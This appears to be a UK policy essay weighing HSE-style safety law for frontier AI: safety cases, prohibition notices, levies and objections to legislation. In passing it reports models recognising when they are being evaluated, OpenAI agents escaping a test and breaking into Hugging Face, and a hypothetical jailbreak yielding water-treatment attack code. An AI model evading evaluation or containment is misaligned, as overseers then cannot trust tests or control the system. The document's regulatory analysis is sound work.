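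HSE already has guidance for hazards whose likelihood nobody can estimate with confidence. *Reducing risks, protecting people* advises precaution when there is good reason to think such a hazard might cause serious harm. This helps a regulator decide whether to act, but not how much a company must spend. To judge that, HSE's inspectors rely on recognised good practice for most hazards.

There is still little established good practice for advanced AI, and companies know more about it than anyone else. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Such standards could serve the same purpose as HSE's approved codes.

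Without them, most prosecutions would depend on who had the burden of proof. Under the 1974 Act, the accused must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, and an AI developer could rarely prove that for a risk nobody can measure. If the prosecution had to prove that doing more was reasonably practicable, the developer would usually win. Parliament or the regulator would therefore have to say which risks are unacceptable, and the lack of such a decision is the first gap on the business committee's list.

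### Safety cases for AI models

Researchers have tried to adapt the safety case to AI since at least 2024, when Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues published *Safety Cases*. The paper describes four arguments a developer might make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that other measures would prevent it from doing so, that it is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

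Goemans and colleagues, including AISI researchers, worked out the argument from inability in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The developer first describes how someone could use the model for a serious cyber attack. It then chooses tasks the model would have to manage, such as finding a flaw in a program, and tests the model under conditions meant to bring out its full ability. If the model fails, the developer argues that the model could not give serious help with the attack. Describing possible attacks resembles listing possible leaks at a gas site, but the final step is weaker because testers may have missed some of the model's ability, and somebody may later give it better tools.

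Developers of the strongest models may no longer be able to use this argument for hacking, since the US government restricted two models in June 2026 partly over their hacking abilities. They would then have to show that safeguards work or that the model itself behaves well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sketches a case for good behaviour, based on a method in which copies of a model argue against each other before a human judge. The developer must show that the model has learned to debate well, that this makes it mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that the intended use can tolerate some mistakes. The argument depends on research problems that were unsolved when the paper appeared.

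Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, warned in 2011 that people asked to make a safety case look for evidence that the system is safe, as happened with the Nimrod. Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that AI companies were unlikely to produce highly convincing safety cases if powerful systems arrived within a few years. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could often distinguish tests from real use. Good behaviour in a test may therefore be poor evidence of good behaviour afterwards, a problem that does not arise with gas tanks.

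These are strong reasons not to treat an accepted safety case as proof of safety, but weaker reasons not to ask for one, because an assessor can refuse a case that lacks evidence. The Building Safety Regulator refused most of the early applications from landlords and learned a good deal about the landlords by doing so.

The regulator would have to require a safety case early enough to cover testing and internal use. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A safety case due only before public release would have come too late. ONR's hold points suggest a better arrangement, in which a company would need separate permission before a large training run, before using the model internally and before releasing it.

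### A notice against a model already in use

Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports that peers called in September 2026 for emergency powers such as an "AI kill switch". The closest power in HSE's law is the prohibition notice, under section 22 of the 1974 Act. Suppose Parliament copied that section into an AI law and gave the power to an inspector at AISI.

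Suppose a Californian company has been selling a model to British customers for three weeks when AISI's testers find a short series of instructions that gets round the model's safeguards. The model then writes code that attacks a controller used in water treatment works. On a test rig, 14 of 20 attempts change the chlorine dose without setting off an alarm.

The inspector has to believe that supplying the model involves a risk of serious personal injury. The rig shows what the code can do, but for someone to be injured, an attacker would also have to find the method and reach a vulnerable controller, and the water company would have to miss the change. The inspector needs the water industry's help to judge those steps. The threshold might be met, because HSE has used a notice to stop a company's poor health checks, where the link to injury was also indirect. The company supplying the model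 would answer that criminals could get the same help from another model.

An HSE inspector can preserve evidence by seizing it, as with a corroded panel. Because an AI developer can change its model overnight, a notice to the developer would have to require it to keep an exact copy of the version tested, along with the records of its use. HSE also publishes its notices, but a published notice about an AI model would have to leave out the method used to attack it.

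The largest problem is deciding what to prohibit. Guarding a lathe protects the people near it, but if the company withdraws the model only in Britain, an attacker abroad can still use it against a British waterworks, while British engineers lose a tool for finding the flaw. To remove the danger, the company would have to fix the safeguard or withdraw the model worldwide, and a British inspector might struggle to enforce that. A narrower order to block the method everywhere and restrict hacking functions until AISI has checked the repair would be easier to defend and more likely to be obeyed.

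If HSE's rules on appeals applied, the notice would normally stay in force during an appeal, and the *Chevron* ruling would let the company use evidence it obtained after the inspector served the notice. The company might win by proving that water companies had repaired nearly all the controllers before then. But Chevron's expert report took 11 months, by which time an AI company might have replaced the model. Technically qualified judges would need to hear the appeal in closed hearings and decide it within days.

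A notice could reverse only part of what had happened:

| What exists when the inspector serves the notice | What the company can still do |
|---|---|
| The model on the company's own servers | Change it or switch it off |
| Copies run by cloud providers under contract | Withdraw them with the providers' help |
| Agents working for customers on its servers | Stop them, but not undo their actions |
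| Attack code that users have saved | Nothing |
| Open weights that people have downloaded | Stop offering new downloads |

Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June showed that a company can take down a hosted model quickly. For open-weight models, an order to stop is useful only before release. The business committee therefore lists the lack of safeguards for irreversible release and the lack of a power to stop as separate gaps.

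### Fees from a handful of rich firms

If six companies shared AISI's £66 million budget equally, each would pay £11 million a year, which they could easily afford. Blaise Metreweli, head of the Secret Intelligence Service, puts worldwide AI spending at more than £2 trillion a year, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

But if one of the six stopped selling in Britain, the regulator would lose a sixth of its income and save very little. HSE spreads its offshore and chemical charges over many operators, so it depends less on any one of them. In every dispute with a company, an AI regulator would know that the company paid for a large part of its staff.

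Charging by the hour would be worse. A thousand hours at HSE's Fee for Intervention rate would cost a leading AI company £188,000, which is too little to deter it, but the company could still fight the bill to protect its reputation. In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was worried that British regulators had too little money compared with the major developers.

A levy set by law would avoid most of this. The Treasury could collect it in proportion to each company's British sales and guarantee the regulator's budget for several years, whatever its inspectors found. Taxpayers could also keep paying, since the cost is small by government standards.

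### Where the comparison is weakest

HSE learned much of what it knows from accidents. AI has had few serious ones, so inspectors have little evidence about which precautions work. Nuclear inspection also began with few accidents, and after the Windscale fire inspectors had to judge reactors of kinds that had never failed. But engineers could test a reactor's pumps, pipes and fuel separately and calculate how faults might combine. Nobody can yet do this reliably with the parts of a large AI model.

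An AI regulator could require companies to report near misses, such as escaped agents and failed safeguards, much as HSE tracks gas leaks offshore. Some data on misuse already exists. Burnham told MPs that organisations reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Regulators may soon be able to use such reports to estimate the risk from hackers, but the reports are little help in judging whether people could lose control of a more capable system.

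AI also changes faster than the industries HSE regulates. An offshore operator must review its safety case at least every five years, while AISI tested more than 30 models in its first three years. Goal-setting law suits this pace better than detailed rules do, but inspectors still need current guidance, and new standards for fuel depots came more than three years after the Buncefield explosion. An AI regulator could require fresh evidence whenever a model gained important new abilities or tools, as ONR does when a nuclear operator changes its plant.

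Foreign ownership alone is a smaller obstacle than it seems, since HSE regulates American oil companies in the North Sea. But their platforms are in British waters, whereas most advanced models are developed and run abroad. Britain's main leverage over foreign developers is access to its market. In October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require tests of their models, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). A developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if, for instance, an energy company used its model. The bill had not become law by the end of November.

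The evaluators' dependence on the companies may be the hardest difference to overcome. HSE also recruits from industry, but its Buxton laboratory can build its own escalator and burn it as a test. AISI cannot build its own versions of the most advanced models, so it needs the developer to supply the model and often to explain how it works. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government could not depend solely on the companies to assess the risks.

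Burnham has suggested placing independent experts inside the AI companies. They would see more than visitors do, including models in training. But they would work every day beside people whose work they might have to stop, and Cullen found that even HSE's visiting railway inspectors trusted companies too much. Rotating the experts and having a public body employ them would reduce the risk that they do the same. Open-weight models and public computing let AISI develop its methods without anyone's permission, but they don't let it do so on the newest closed models.

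### The case against new powers

On 6 December Reynolds, the business secretary, argued for the government that a British law cannot slow the development of the most advanced models, because they come from the United States and China. He said a law could, however, persuade companies to keep their models out of Britain, which would then lack the tools to defend itself against attackers who had them. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law. He would rather rely on the regulators of particular industries, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026), and on the international agreement that Britain hopes to reach during its G20 presidency in 2027.

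Smith adds that in October somebody used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts think about 70% of websites use. A country that waits longer for the best models will find such flaws later. Smith also objects that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion with almost no parliamentary scrutiny. He cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States.

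Others oppose legislating too early. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, the Conservative government that left office in 2024 said it would legislate only if four conditions were met: existing measures were inadequate, it had found a targeted remedy, it doubted that all companies would keep voluntary promises, and existing law could not deal with the risk. These conditions guard against a law that locks in immature science, or one that large companies can follow more easily than small ones.

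The delay figures support this case less than Smith suggests. Britain had no law on advanced models, so such a law cannot have caused its 7%. The gap with the EU is four releases in every hundred, and other European laws may explain part of it. A few delays could still matter a lot if they affected the best models for cyber defence.

Metreweli made the opposite argument the day before Reynolds spoke. She wanted developers to let independent researchers examine their models, including open-weight models, before release, and compared this with the checks on aircraft and medicines. A right to examine a model need not slow its development, and slower development was Reynolds's main objection to legislation. Judging by the government's October clause, ministers seem to accept some compulsory testing where essential services are at risk.

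Much therefore depends on how long the tests would take. Companies already give AISI a few weeks with many of their models, so giving AISI a legal right to those weeks would delay launches very little. If AISI built a queue like the Building Safety Regulator's, companies would have good reason to launch elsewhere first.
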